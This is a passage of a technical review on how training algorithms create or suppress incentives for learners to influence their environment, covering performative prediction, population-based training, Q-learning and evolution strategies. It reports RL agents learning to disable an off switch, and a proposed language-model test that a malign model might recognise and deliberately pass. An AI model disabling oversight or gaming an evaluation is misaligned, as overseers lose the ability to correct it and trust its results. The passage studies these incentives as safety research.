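In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask when a forecaster whose predictions affect events will still report honestly. They assume a strictly proper scoring rule, under which the honest probability earns the highest expected score if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Let *f*(*p*) be the true probability of an event after the forecaster predicts it with probability *p*. A prediction is honest when *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*.

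A forecaster that maximises its expected score, accounting for its forecast's effect on the outcome, generally does not choose a fixed point. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point is not the best prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if *f* is random and sufficiently smooth, the best prediction is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range. Performatively stable predictions, however, are exactly the fixed points.

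To train towards stable predictions, one can use a stop-gradient. This is a software instruction that passes a number on unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. Treutlein and Hudson work through the case of a yes-or-no event. With the quadratic scoring rule, the full derivative of the expected score comes to

4(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *f*′(*p*)(4*p* − 2).

The first term moves the prediction towards the true probability. The second rewards the forecaster for making the event more predictable. If higher predictions make the event more likely, the second term raises predictions that are above ½ and lowers those that are below it. A stop-gradient on *f*(*p*) removes only the second term.

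Ordinary supervised training treats the outcome as given by default. The model makes a prediction, the event happens or doesn't, and the algorithm differentiates the score with the outcome held fixed. On average, this update equals the one with the stop-gradient.

But Oesterheld and colleagues warn that policy gradients would lead back to the performative optimum, as would a Q-function trained on randomly chosen predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-run policy gradient led to the stable policy instead. The results differ because of when the influence arrives. In the forecasting problem, the prediction affects the outcome that determines its own score, so the inherited-state argument doesn't apply. The algorithm tries out predictions and reinforces those that score well, whatever the reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit arrives one run later, so the algorithm never credits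 it to the action that caused it.

A one-run policy gradient thus does not protect against influence within a run. A recommender that changes a reader's mood with its first post and collects the clicks before the visit ends would receive full credit for doing so. The path-specific objective itself has to block that route. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search over learning algorithms could also get around a stop-gradient, because if it ranks algorithms by their accumulated scores, it will select those that optimise the full score.

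Stop-gradients also don't protect the delicate state from side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The example has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Working through their formula shows that small stop-gradient updates move a forecast that starts at 50% down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% up to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but in the second case the bank probably fails. That outcome results from the starting point and the readers' reactions, and no part of the training selected it for its score.

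A stop-gradient is similar to a baseline value that the designers record again each time. In both cases, the current state affects the score, but the forecaster gets no credit for changing it.

### Algorithms that reach one solution or the other

Most researchers in the field regard stability as second best. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a stable solution as an easier substitute for the optimal one, which deployers usually want. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining may settle on a stable model that is poor and possibly unfair.

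Stability alone is not enough, because a learner can settle at a stable point that is worse than the optimum. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* describes a shop whose model sets prices, with demand falling as the price rises. Suppose the shop sells 10 − *x* items at a price of *x*. The best price is 5, which brings in 25. A learner that treats current demand as fixed will keep raising the price in small steps as long as anyone is buying, so it passes 5 and stops at 10, where nobody buys. In a related example, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues observed repeated gradient descent going past the optimum and settling at a stable point with a higher loss.

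Designers who give a recommender a path-specific objective want it to take into account that a good headline gets more clicks, but not that a post can lead to more clicks by changing the reader's politics. The recommender should be optimal with respect to the first effect and only stable with respect to the second. Retraining on past data doesn't separate the two effects because it treats all the data as given.

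Stability has become much easier to guarantee. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop all assumptions about how people respond to the model. They prove that choosing at random among the models a no-regret algorithm has produced gives a stable mixture. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss ends up almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. Using a mixture avoids the problem that a stable single model may not exist or may be very hard to compute.

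The result also holds when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models. For example, a listener's taste in music may depend on years of playlists. Stability then means that no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually arose.

Regret is calculated with those data held fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of having influenced them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperation loses ½ compared with defecting in the same inherited state. The average rate of cooperation of a no-regret algorithm must therefore fall to zero, even though always cooperating would have earned more. Farina and Perdomo mention that stable solutions can have the worst possible performative risk, as in this game. The decline in cooperation is the right result for designers who want to discourage the influence, but the theorem doesn't limit how far people's tastes may drift along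 the way.

Reaching the optimum requires information about how the data respond to the deployed model. One method, performative gradient descent, adds the missing part of the gradient, which is the average of the loss times the gradient of the data's log-probability (ICLR Blogposts). This term also uses a score function, but for the world's response instead of the agent's action, so the designers need a model of that response.

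Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose deployed policy changes both the rewards and how the environment moves from state to state. Earlier algorithms in this area retrained repeatedly and were designed only to find stable policies, which can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount. Chen and Huang's algorithm estimates the full gradient by comparing the values of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. They prove that the algorithm reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time if a bonus for random behaviour is strong enough relative to the environment's response.

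In the prisoner's dilemma, such a comparison would give the slope of +½ and lead towards cooperation. The designers would only need to give each version time to shape its environment and then prefer the one with the higher reward. They would not need to know that cooperating changes the next run, or even that the runs are connected.

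## Experiments with population-based training, evolution strategies and Q-learning

In population-based training, each learner spends some time in its own environment, and an outer loop then compares their results and keeps the best learners. Krueger and colleagues used it to test whether an outer loop could make a supposedly myopic learner cooperate without any change to the reward.

### Population-based training

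Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent doesn't learn by itself. Engineers often train a new model for every combination of settings they want to try. Population-based training instead adjusts the settings while the learners train, by repeating four steps:

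1. Each learner takes a number of ordinary gradient steps with its own settings.
2. The algorithm evaluates each learner, for instance by its average reward over its last ten episodes.
3. A learner in the bottom 20% discards its parameters and settings and copies those of a random learner in the top 20%.
4. The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

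Krueger and colleagues use a variant that perturbs the settings of all learners, not just the new copies.

The evaluation in step 2 can use a different score from the gradient steps. Jaderberg and colleagues see this as a major advantage, because gradients often can't directly optimise the quantity that engineers care about. For example, they used ordinary gradient steps to train a system to translate English into German, but ranked the learners by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. The system's BLEU score on the final test rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

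In a toy problem from the same paper, two learners each have to bring two numbers from 0.9 down to 0, but one learner's gradient moves only the first number and the other's moves only the second. Training separately, each gets stuck at a score of about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and then slightly changes its direction, they reach the optimum. Most of the improvement comes from the copying. This outer loop brings both numbers down, which neither gradient does alone. In the same way, ranking recommenders by real clicks can bring back an incentive that their gradient steps left out.

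### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues call their test environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on separate pieces of code. A learner fails a test if it gives up some performance now to change a persistent shared state and do better later.

In one supervised learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers in each run. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next run instead of varying with variance *σ*². With squared error as the loss, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current run's expected loss and reduces the next run's by *σ*², so influencing the next run lowers the long-run loss if *σ*² is above 0.25.

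The other test is the prisoner's dilemma described above, in which the agent plays against its own last action. A single parameter determines how often a learner cooperates, and it starts at a random value, so some learners initially cooperate more than others. The inner loop is REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero. In both tests, the outer loop tunes the learning rate and ranks learners only by their result in the last run of each interval.

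The learners almost always passed without an outer loop but often failed with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the prisoner's dilemma, and the learners came to cooperate only when the population was large enough and the interval between copies was short enough. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that does exceptionally well by cooperating, and the outer loop then copies that learner's parameters to others. A short interval lets the outer loop do this more often and leaves the inner loop less time to train the learners back towards defection.

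Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented a simple environment of this kind in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. They argued that adding an outer loop to a system that learns while in use can create an incentive for the system to change its own data.

The conditions that produced failure are far from normal practice. Jaderberg and colleagues used between 10 and 80 learners and found 20 to 40 sufficient. Between copies, their game-playing agents took one million to ten million environment steps, and their translation systems took 2,000 gradient steps. The unit tests show that population-based training can reveal the incentive, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so at ordinary settings.

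### Failure with an interval of one

The most surprising failures occurred when the outer loop ranked the learners after every run (an interval of one). Cooperating always lowers the current run's reward, so one might expect this ranking to favour defectors.

To explain the result, Krueger and colleagues imagine five learners with no inner loop. All five always cooperate and get a reward of 0. Then learner 1 switches to defecting. It still benefits from its last cooperation, so it gets ½, and the outer loop copies it over learner 2. In the next run, learner 1 inherits its own defection and gets −½. Learner 2 now defects too, but it inherits the cooperation of the learner it replaced, so it gets ½.

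Krueger and colleagues stop at this point and remark that the cycle repeats. If we keep applying the rules, however, the defectors die out. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and ties for last place go to the learner with the lower number:

| Run | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, ½ | C, 0 | C, 0 | copies learner 1 over learner 2 |
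| 2 | D, −½ | D, ½ | C, 0 | copies learner 2 over learner 1 (no change) |
| 3 | D, −½ | D, −½ | C, 0 | copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | C, −1 | D, −½ | C, 0 | copies a cooperator over learner 1 (no change) |
| 5 | C, 0 | D, −½ | C, 0 | copies a cooperator over learner 2 |
| 6 | C, 0 | C, −1 | C, 0 | copies a cooperator over learner 2 (no change) |
| 7 | C, 0 | C, 0 | C, 0 | has nothing left to correct |

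Defecting benefits each learner only once. After that, a defector bears the effects of its own earlier defections, while cooperators keep benefiting from their own cooperation.

The example explains why cooperation persists once it is common, but not how it becomes common. A single cooperator among defectors would get −1 in its first run, and the outer loop would overwrite it immediately. But the learners in the actual test start with random policies, so many of them already cooperate fairly often. A learner's previous action usually came from nearly the same policy as its current one, so learners that cooperate more tend to get higher rewards even in a single run. The ranking, which uses rewards from only one run, therefore favors cooperation, consistent with the long-run slope of +½.

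To isolate the effect of the longer time-scale on which an outer loop can work, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with REINFORCE as the outer loop, which adjusted the parameters to increase the total reward of the last *T* runs. Cooperation now appeared only when *T* was greater than one, as we would expect from the slopes for one run and for several.

### Q-learning

The same correlation can cause failure without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero. The agent valued each action by that action's average reward so far and explored at random 10% of the time.

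The researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, which made its initial value for defecting −½, and fixed the starting state as "cooperate". Without this initialization, the agent always learned to defect. With it, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, typically in 80–90% of runs. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the experiments from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they haven't proved that it would last forever.

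In the agents that cooperated, the values of both actions hovered around −0.07. The value of cooperating is −1 plus the fraction of cooperations that followed another cooperation, so that fraction must be about 93%. The value of defecting is −½ plus the fraction of defections that followed a cooperation, which must be about 43%. The difference of 50 percentage points matches the break-even point calculated earlier. The average reward of −0.07 also implies that the agent cooperated about 86% of the time, which agrees with the observed range.

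The balance maintains itself. When a cooperating agent explores by defecting, it gets ½, which raises the value of defecting. If that value overtakes the value of cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly, but each defection then follows another and gets −½. The value of defecting falls until the agent goes back to cooperating. The other 20 agents settled on defection, with values of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

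This failure depends on the agent being unable to observe the last action. If it could, it would keep separate values for each situation, and defecting would be worth ½ more than cooperating in both.

### Newcomblike environments

The prisoner's dilemma against one's past self is closely related to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take either an opaque box alone or that box together with a transparent one containing $1,000. Someone who can predict your behaviour has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if they expect you to take it alone. Taking both boxes always gets you an extra $1,000, but people who take one box end up richer.

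Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study such situations in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that takes one box gets 10 if the box is full and 0 otherwise, while a learner that takes both gets 15 if it is full and 5 otherwise. The chance that the box is full equals the probability with which the learner's policy takes one box. Multiplying the rewards in Krueger and colleagues' game by 10 and adding 10 gives the same payoffs, with cooperating in place of taking one box. In Krueger and colleagues' game, though, the learner's previous action replaces the prediction.

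Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the learner follows that policy. This is similar to performative stability. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, even though taking one box is optimal. They prove that if a learner's estimates of action values become accurate in the long run, and it gradually comes to choose only the best actions, then any policy it converges to is ratifiable.

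The theorem does not guarantee that Q-learning will eventually defect. It doesn't apply to Krueger and colleagues' agent, because that agent never stops exploring. It also restricts only where a learner can settle, and some learners never settle. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the learner will choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that nearly always picks the higher-valued action cannot follow that policy.

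Bell and colleagues also prove limits on how often a learner can take each action in the long run as its exploration fades. These rule out a lasting mixture such as 86% cooperation in the Newcomb version of the game, which would require always cooperating and always defecting to earn the same. The limits still allow a learner that cooperates in almost every run and has ever rarer bouts of defection. This learner never converges to any policy, but for practical purposes it fails the unit test.

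Other methods assign values to whole policies instead of actions, and Bell and colleagues report that these methods usually converge to the policy with the highest reward, which here means taking one box. Population-based training is one of these methods because it ranks whole learners. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Doing so is sensible if the goal is high reward, but it would make it harder for designers to keep an agent from exploiting its influence on later runs.

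### Context swapping

To prevent these failures, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping. They train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's rankings of the population, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking.

A cooperator still loses ½, but the benefit of 1 now goes to whichever learner enters that copy next. Since population-based training ranks learners against each other, cooperating hurts a learner's rank both by lowering its own score and by raising a rival's. In the five-learner example, the defector would move to a copy where another learner had just cooperated, so it would get ½ again. The learner that took its old place would get −1 if it cooperated, and would probably be the next one replaced.

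In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the undesirable behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also made all 30 Q-learning agents defect, because an agent's own last action no longer determined its current state.

The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Frequent copying may be the cause, for two conjectured reasons. First, one lineage can quickly take over most of such a small population, so the learner that benefits from an act of cooperation is often a copy of the learner that cooperated. Second, when nearly all the learners are alike, their ranking depends more on luck.

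Context swapping keeps the reward for cooperating but ensures that another learner receives it. A population of cooperators would still earn more in total than a population of defectors, so a further outer loop that compared whole populations could reveal the incentive again. The method also assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect each other, which would be hard to guarantee if they were groups of people who talk to one another. It did not work well in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender.

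### Different algorithms in the same environment

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt study another incentive that depends on the training algorithm. They consider environments where the action taken may differ from the one the agent's policy chose, for example because a supervisor intervened or a robot's motor was faulty. They ask whether the agent will learn to avoid such modifications.

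The experiments compared four algorithms. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. Two versions of Sarsa use a specific next action instead. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the agent's policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment carried out. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries out variations of the whole policy and moves towards those with the highest total reward.

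In one environment, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal, unless the agent first makes a detour to disable its off switch. In another, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky on its way. This earns a small reward, but makes many of its later actions random. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 15 times in each environment:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
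|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose actions as if their later actions would never be modified, so disabling the off switch appears to waste time and the whisky appears to be a reward with no drawback. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy account for the modifications, so they avoid the whisky but also disable the switch. The results for Virtual Sarsa are somewhat less clear than the table suggests, because individual agents alternated between strategies during training.

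In a third environment, where a supervisor checks the policy in an imperfect simulation, the algorithms again learned different behaviour from the same rewards.

An algorithm's behaviour depends on the exact equation it solves in the long run. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following, but Langlois and Everitt show that this is wrong. Both versions of Sarsa learn about their current policy, yet they behave in opposite ways.

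They express this in terms of causal influence diagrams. The diagram that describes what an algorithm optimises may differ from the diagram of the environment that produces its data. In the true diagram of the off-switch environment, a path runs from the agent's actions through the switch to its later rewards. Q-learning in effect optimises a diagram without the supervisor's interventions, so it has no incentive to prevent them. Designers can use such blind spots deliberately, but they have to check which diagram their algorithm optimises, because a path test on the true diagram doesn't reveal this.

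How the designers record the data can also affect what an algorithm disregards. If they logged the action the agent chose after drinking instead of the one it took, Q-learning would treat drunkenness as part of the environment and learn to avoid the whisky.

No algorithm is safe in every environment. Q-learning does not interfere with the off switch, but it can fail the prisoner's dilemma test. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proof assumes that the agent observes the state, which Krueger and colleagues' agent cannot do.

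None of these experiments used a path-specific score. The learners received the actual reward or loss, including the part that came from states they had influenced. The experiments therefore test whether training reveals an incentive that is still in the score, not whether it restores one that the score has removed.

We can work out what a path-specific score should do in the unit tests. Suppose the outer loop in the five-learner example always scored learners as if the last action had been "cooperate". Each defector would then get ½ in every run, and each cooperator 0. The outer loop would copy a defector over a cooperator after each run, and after four runs everyone would defect. If the outer loop ranked learners by their actual rewards, the original result would return.

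### Outer loops in language-model training

Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), cites Krueger and colleagues' experiments as evidence that outer loops can favour cooperation across episodes. He also thinks that such loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Recent work on large language models partly tests this view.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned language models with evolution strategies instead of gradients in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). In each round, they made 30 variants of a model by adding random noise to all of its parameters, and scored each one. They then shifted the model towards the variants with above-average scores and away from the others. Researchers had widely assumed that this kind of search would be hopeless for models with billions of parameters. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on much smaller networks.

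They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. With the evolution strategy, the largest Qwen model they tested, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 31.2% correct to 66.8%. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods that use gradients, reached 55.1% and 54.2% at best. In most cases, the evolution strategy matched them with less than a fifth as many training evaluations.

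Later comparisons are less favourable to evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found them within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO, but could not reproduce their large advantage. It suggests that differences in implementation or settings may be responsible. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also found that the two methods reach similar accuracy, though they change the parameters in different ways.

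Selection among whole models is therefore not inherently weak. If it can compete with gradient-based reinforcement learning using only 30 variants at a time, Carlsmith's general expectation looks doubtful for this kind of loop. But these experiments used selection as the main training method and ran it for many rounds, including 1,000 in one of Qiu and colleagues' tasks. A company that compares three versions of a recommender every quarter makes far fewer choices, and gradient descent may undo part of their effect in between. The results don't show that such occasional selection is strong.

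How the designers score the variants determines whether an evolution strategy would favour influence on later runs. Each Countdown puzzle starts afresh, so the variants have no persistent shared state to exploit. If each variant instead talked to the same user on several days and received a single score for the whole period, the method would favour variants that used the first conversation to make the later ones go better. This is because it credits the total score to the variant and not to any particular action.

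Some researchers value evolution strategies for this ability to connect separate pieces of behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them because its training has to reward a relationship between two outputs, the model's direct answer to a question and its answer about its own knowledge. This is difficult to do with ordinary gradient-based training.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy had a safety advantage. They rewarded a model for short answers, without checking whether the answers were correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the penalty for departing from the original model was large enough. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the evolution strategy optimises the average score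 of many slightly different models, so a trick that works only for one exact set of parameters doesn't help much. Averaging would not protect against influence that survives small changes to the parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time benefits almost as much as one that cooperates 91% of the time.

Evolution strategies may also change behaviour that the score does not measure. Several papers report that models trained this way forget more of their earlier abilities than models trained with GRPO. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes this mainly to overfitting and finds that suitable settings largely prevent it. If training changed how a model treats its users in this way, the change would be a side effect, because it would not have raised any variant's score.

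### The unit test for language models

Krueger has proposed running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models, in a post titled *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*. A system is consequence-blind if it doesn't act on incentives to influence its environment. Krueger expects ordinary pretraining on text to produce such a system, but wants to check.

The test is hard to apply to a pretrained language model because it evaluates learning algorithms, and the model is the product of one. Somebody has to tell the model its goal, perhaps by describing the game in a prompt, but the result might then depend heavily on the wording. A model might also cooperate because it is imitating people in its training data who plan ahead. A commenter on the post considers this a central obstacle, since we have no reliable way to distinguish a model's own behaviour from that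 of a character it is simulating. Another suggestion in the comments is to make the test very unlike the training data, for instance by using an invented language.

Krueger prefers to fine-tune the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning. If it still cooperated, he would regard this as "fairly strong evidence that the system is malign" and advise against deploying it. But a malign model might recognise the test, especially since the original paper is probably in its training data, and defect to pass. He therefore suggests using more complicated environments that are harder to recognise, and testing models before they are capable enough to recognise them.

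The post reports no results, and nobody appears to have published any since. Anyone who runs the test will also need to choose the fine-tuning algorithm carefully. A one-run policy gradient pushes towards defection on average, so cooperation that persisted through long training would need another explanation. With Q-learning, a third of Krueger and colleagues' agents cooperated under the special initialization, and each agent consisted of little more than two numbers.

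## Whether the training score really leaves out the delicate state

No environment provides a path-specific score, so designers have to calculate it. A mistake in the calculation can bring back the incentives that the objective removes.

### Why experiments cannot supply the score

An experiment can be enough when the effects end within a single step. When they last longer, designers run into a problem that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate with the AIDS drug AZT. The drug can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose we ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia then has to take two values at once, its value with AZT when it affects survival directly and its value without AZT when it determines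 the antibiotics.

Avin and colleagues call a variable like this a recanting witness. A variable is a recanting witness if the action reaches it along a kept path, and a kept path and a dropped path both lead from it to the outcome. They prove that if the graph contains a recanting witness, no set of experiments can determine the path-specific effect. If it contains none, and no hidden factor affects two variables, experiments can determine the effect. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because in their graph headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

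In a delicate environment with several steps, the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness, because the score includes its direct effect on later rewards but leaves out its effect through the delicate state. Removing the direct link between the two states would not help much, because the agent's next action usually depends on the robust state and affects both states.

The proof uses two models that predict the same results for every possible experiment but give different path-specific effects. In a recommender version of the proof, the delicate state is the reader's mood. One third of readers finish a new article, whereas two thirds would finish the default one. Finishing an article puts a reader in a good mood. The next day, a reader clicks if they finished the article or are in a good mood. To score the new article, we have to combine whether each reader finishes it with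 the mood the same reader would have had after the default.

Two quite different populations fit these facts:

| Who finishes what | Share who click in the path-specific calculation |
|---|---|
| One third finish only the new article, two thirds only the default | 100% |
| One third finish both, one third only the default, one third neither | 67% |

Nobody can read both articles for the first time on the same morning, so no experiment can distinguish the populations. If another article had a known score of 80%, the designers could not tell which of the two was better.

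They can get a single answer by assuming more. If they assume that a reader's reactions to the two articles are independent, the score is 78%, which is wrong for both populations in the table. Statisticians face the same choice. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes an approach that assumes certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) notes that such effects generally cannot be estimated without stronger assumptions. Avin and colleagues point out that linear models are an exception.

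A simulator avoids the problem because its designers wrote the rules. They can run the same simulated reader twice with the same random numbers, once for each article, and combine the results. But if they fitted the simulator to experimental data, the problem remains. One simulator could contain the first population and another the second, and both would match the data perfectly but give different scores. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that a simulator computes the path-specific score correctly.

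However, an inaccurate score does not necessarily restore the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues observe that all their approximations remove the control incentive, even when the estimates are poor, because the inserted value doesn't depend on the action. A recommender with a wrong guess about readers' moods may choose worse articles, but changing those moods still doesn't raise its score. The incentive returns when the inserted value, or something else in the score, responds to the agent's influence.

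### How real effects get back into the score

The delicate state gets back into the score most simply when the system is trained on logged rewards, which turns the score back into the ordinary return. A company might well use a simulated score during development and switch to live clicks after launch, since live clicks are easier to get and look more realistic.

Refitting a reward model is a less obvious case. The score depends on a value for the delicate state and a rule for how rewards depend on that value. Designers can often update the rule safely if they measure the delicate state and give it to the model as an input. The model then learns from angry users' data how angry users click, and the designers can still query it for calm ones. If they don't measure anger, the model learns only that users now click more on certain posts. It can't separate the change in mood from anything else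 that happened, so the recommender's past influence becomes part of the score. The same applies to a simulator refitted to recent behaviour.

The baseline value can also reflect the influence if the designers record it at the moment of choice, as in Farquhar and colleagues' general formula for a fixed state. Their recommender simulation instead computes the outer loop's score with users' preferences from the start of training. The two baselines can be the same in a single run that begins from a fresh environment, but they differ when the delicate state persists.

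### A constructed example with ten runs

A constructed example with the barging payoffs shows how large the difference can be. As before, the payoff is 1 for the long path, 10 for the short path if it is clear and 0 if it isn't, and 0 for barging. But now the person stays in the river for all later runs. Each run allows two actions, so an agent can either take the long path, which uses both, or barge and then try the short path.

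We can compare two lineages, each in its own copy of the world. One takes the long path whenever the person is in the way. The other barges during the first run and always takes the short path afterwards.

Suppose the designers record the person's position before every run and hold it fixed while they score that run. The first lineage never finds the short path clear, so it scores 1 in each of the ten runs, for a total of 10. The barging lineage scores 0 in its first run, because the score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. Its other nine runs start with the person already in the river, so it scores 10 each time, for a total of 90. If the designers instead record the position once, before the first run, and use it for every run, the short path never scores anything, so the barging lineage gets 0.

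| What the designers add up over ten runs | Long-path lineage | Barging lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reward | 10 | 100 |
| Score with the position recorded before every run | 10 | 90 |
| Score with the position recorded once, before the first run | 10 | 0 |

So recording a new baseline before every run removes only a ninth of the barger's advantage. All ten scores are computed correctly from the path-specific formula, and the formula works as intended for a single run.

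Whether training favours barging depends on which actions it compares. If the agent can see where the person is, a one-run policy gradient compares actions that share a starting position. When the person is on the path, the long path scores 1 and barging scores 0, so the update favours the long path. When the person is already in the river, the short path scores 10 and the update favours it, but those later 10s never reinforce the barging that made them possible.

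This protection is fragile. If the return carries over from one run to the next with a discount factor *γ*, always taking the long path is worth 1/(1 − *γ*) and barging first is worth 10*γ*/(1 − *γ*), so barging is worth more whenever *γ* is above 0.1. The threshold was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it depends heavily on how much reward the influence brings.

An outer loop that ranks the lineages by their total scores favours the barger by 90 to 10. Ranking them by the tenth run alone would also favour the barger, by 10 to 1, but ranking them by the first run alone would favour the long path by 1 to 0. With the permanent baseline, the barger loses under all three rankings.

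The lineages could also all share one world, with the position recorded before every run. If the others, like the barger, take the short path once it is clear, the barger gets 0 in the first run while everyone else gets 1, and everyone gets 10 in each later run. The barger ends up with 90 and the others with 91. An outer loop within this population would therefore select slightly against barging, because only the barger gives up a point in the first run, while all of them share the benefit. However, a group without a barger would score only 10 per lineage, so designers who compared whole groups would prefer the group in which a lineage had barged.

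The person may end up in the river even if no part of training favours it. Suppose an agent acts at random one time in ten, choosing equally among the three actions. The chance that its first action in a run is an accidental barge is one in thirty. After 100 runs, the chance of at least one such accident is more than 96%, and in this world one is enough to put the person in the river. The policy gradient neither reinforces nor undoes this side effect, and the agent benefits from the clear path in every later run.

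The permanent baseline also has a drawback. If the person had gone home, the agent would keep taking the long path and lose 9 points per run, because the score would still be calculated as if the person were on the short path. A baseline that designers record before every run reflects such changes whether or not an agent caused them. To include only the changes the agent didn't cause, the designers need to know how the delicate state would have developed without the agent. A recommender company could estimate this from a group of users who never see the recommender's choices, provided those users don't pick up new opinions from everyone else.

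Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, partly serves this purpose. Farquhar and colleagues interpret it as a restricted policy baseline with two defects. Learners eventually return to copies they have used before, so the method weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also keep drifting apart instead of being reset to match the start of each new decision.

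### Persistent state in language-model agents

The example depends on changes from earlier runs persisting into later ones. They often do when language models act through software tools. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during reinforcement learning, has to save more than the text a model produces, because tool actions usually change files and running programs, which influences later actions and rewards. It restores the state inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks writes to the outside. Its guarantee doesn't cover deployments where the agent can write to remote services or to folders on the host machine.

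That boundary also matters for baselines. If designers start every run from the same saved copy of the sandbox, everything inside it has a permanent baseline. But a shared database or online document outside the sandbox keeps the changes earlier runs made.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) studies what remains after an agent's session ends. In one example, an agent's preference for a date format stays in a shared tool registry. A second agent later calls the same tool, expecting American dates, and receives the first agent's format, although the two never exchanged data. In a small test with Llama-3.1-8B, how long an influence lasted depended a good deal on its type. Preferences and instructions introduced earlier still affected the model at the tenth turn in all ten trials, while an assigned persona persisted in only one. The model always corrected false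 facts.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a prohibited strategy can survive in messages and shared files and become part of another agent's input. An agent that is unlikely to invent a harmful shortcut may still be likely to follow one that appears to be the established plan. Similarly, the one-run learner in the barging example would never clear the path on purpose but uses it once it is clear.

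These papers show that the channel exists, but not that training selects for its use. The spread described in *Collective Loss of Control* requires no change to a model's parameters. To find out whether training selects for the channel's use, one would have to check whether changes made in one run raise the scores of later runs, and whether any update or ranking credits those scores to the learner that made the changes.

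### Approval based on predictions or outcomes

Designers who can't compute the counterfactual could ask somebody to judge each action in advance. *MONA* takes this approach, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In state *s*, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

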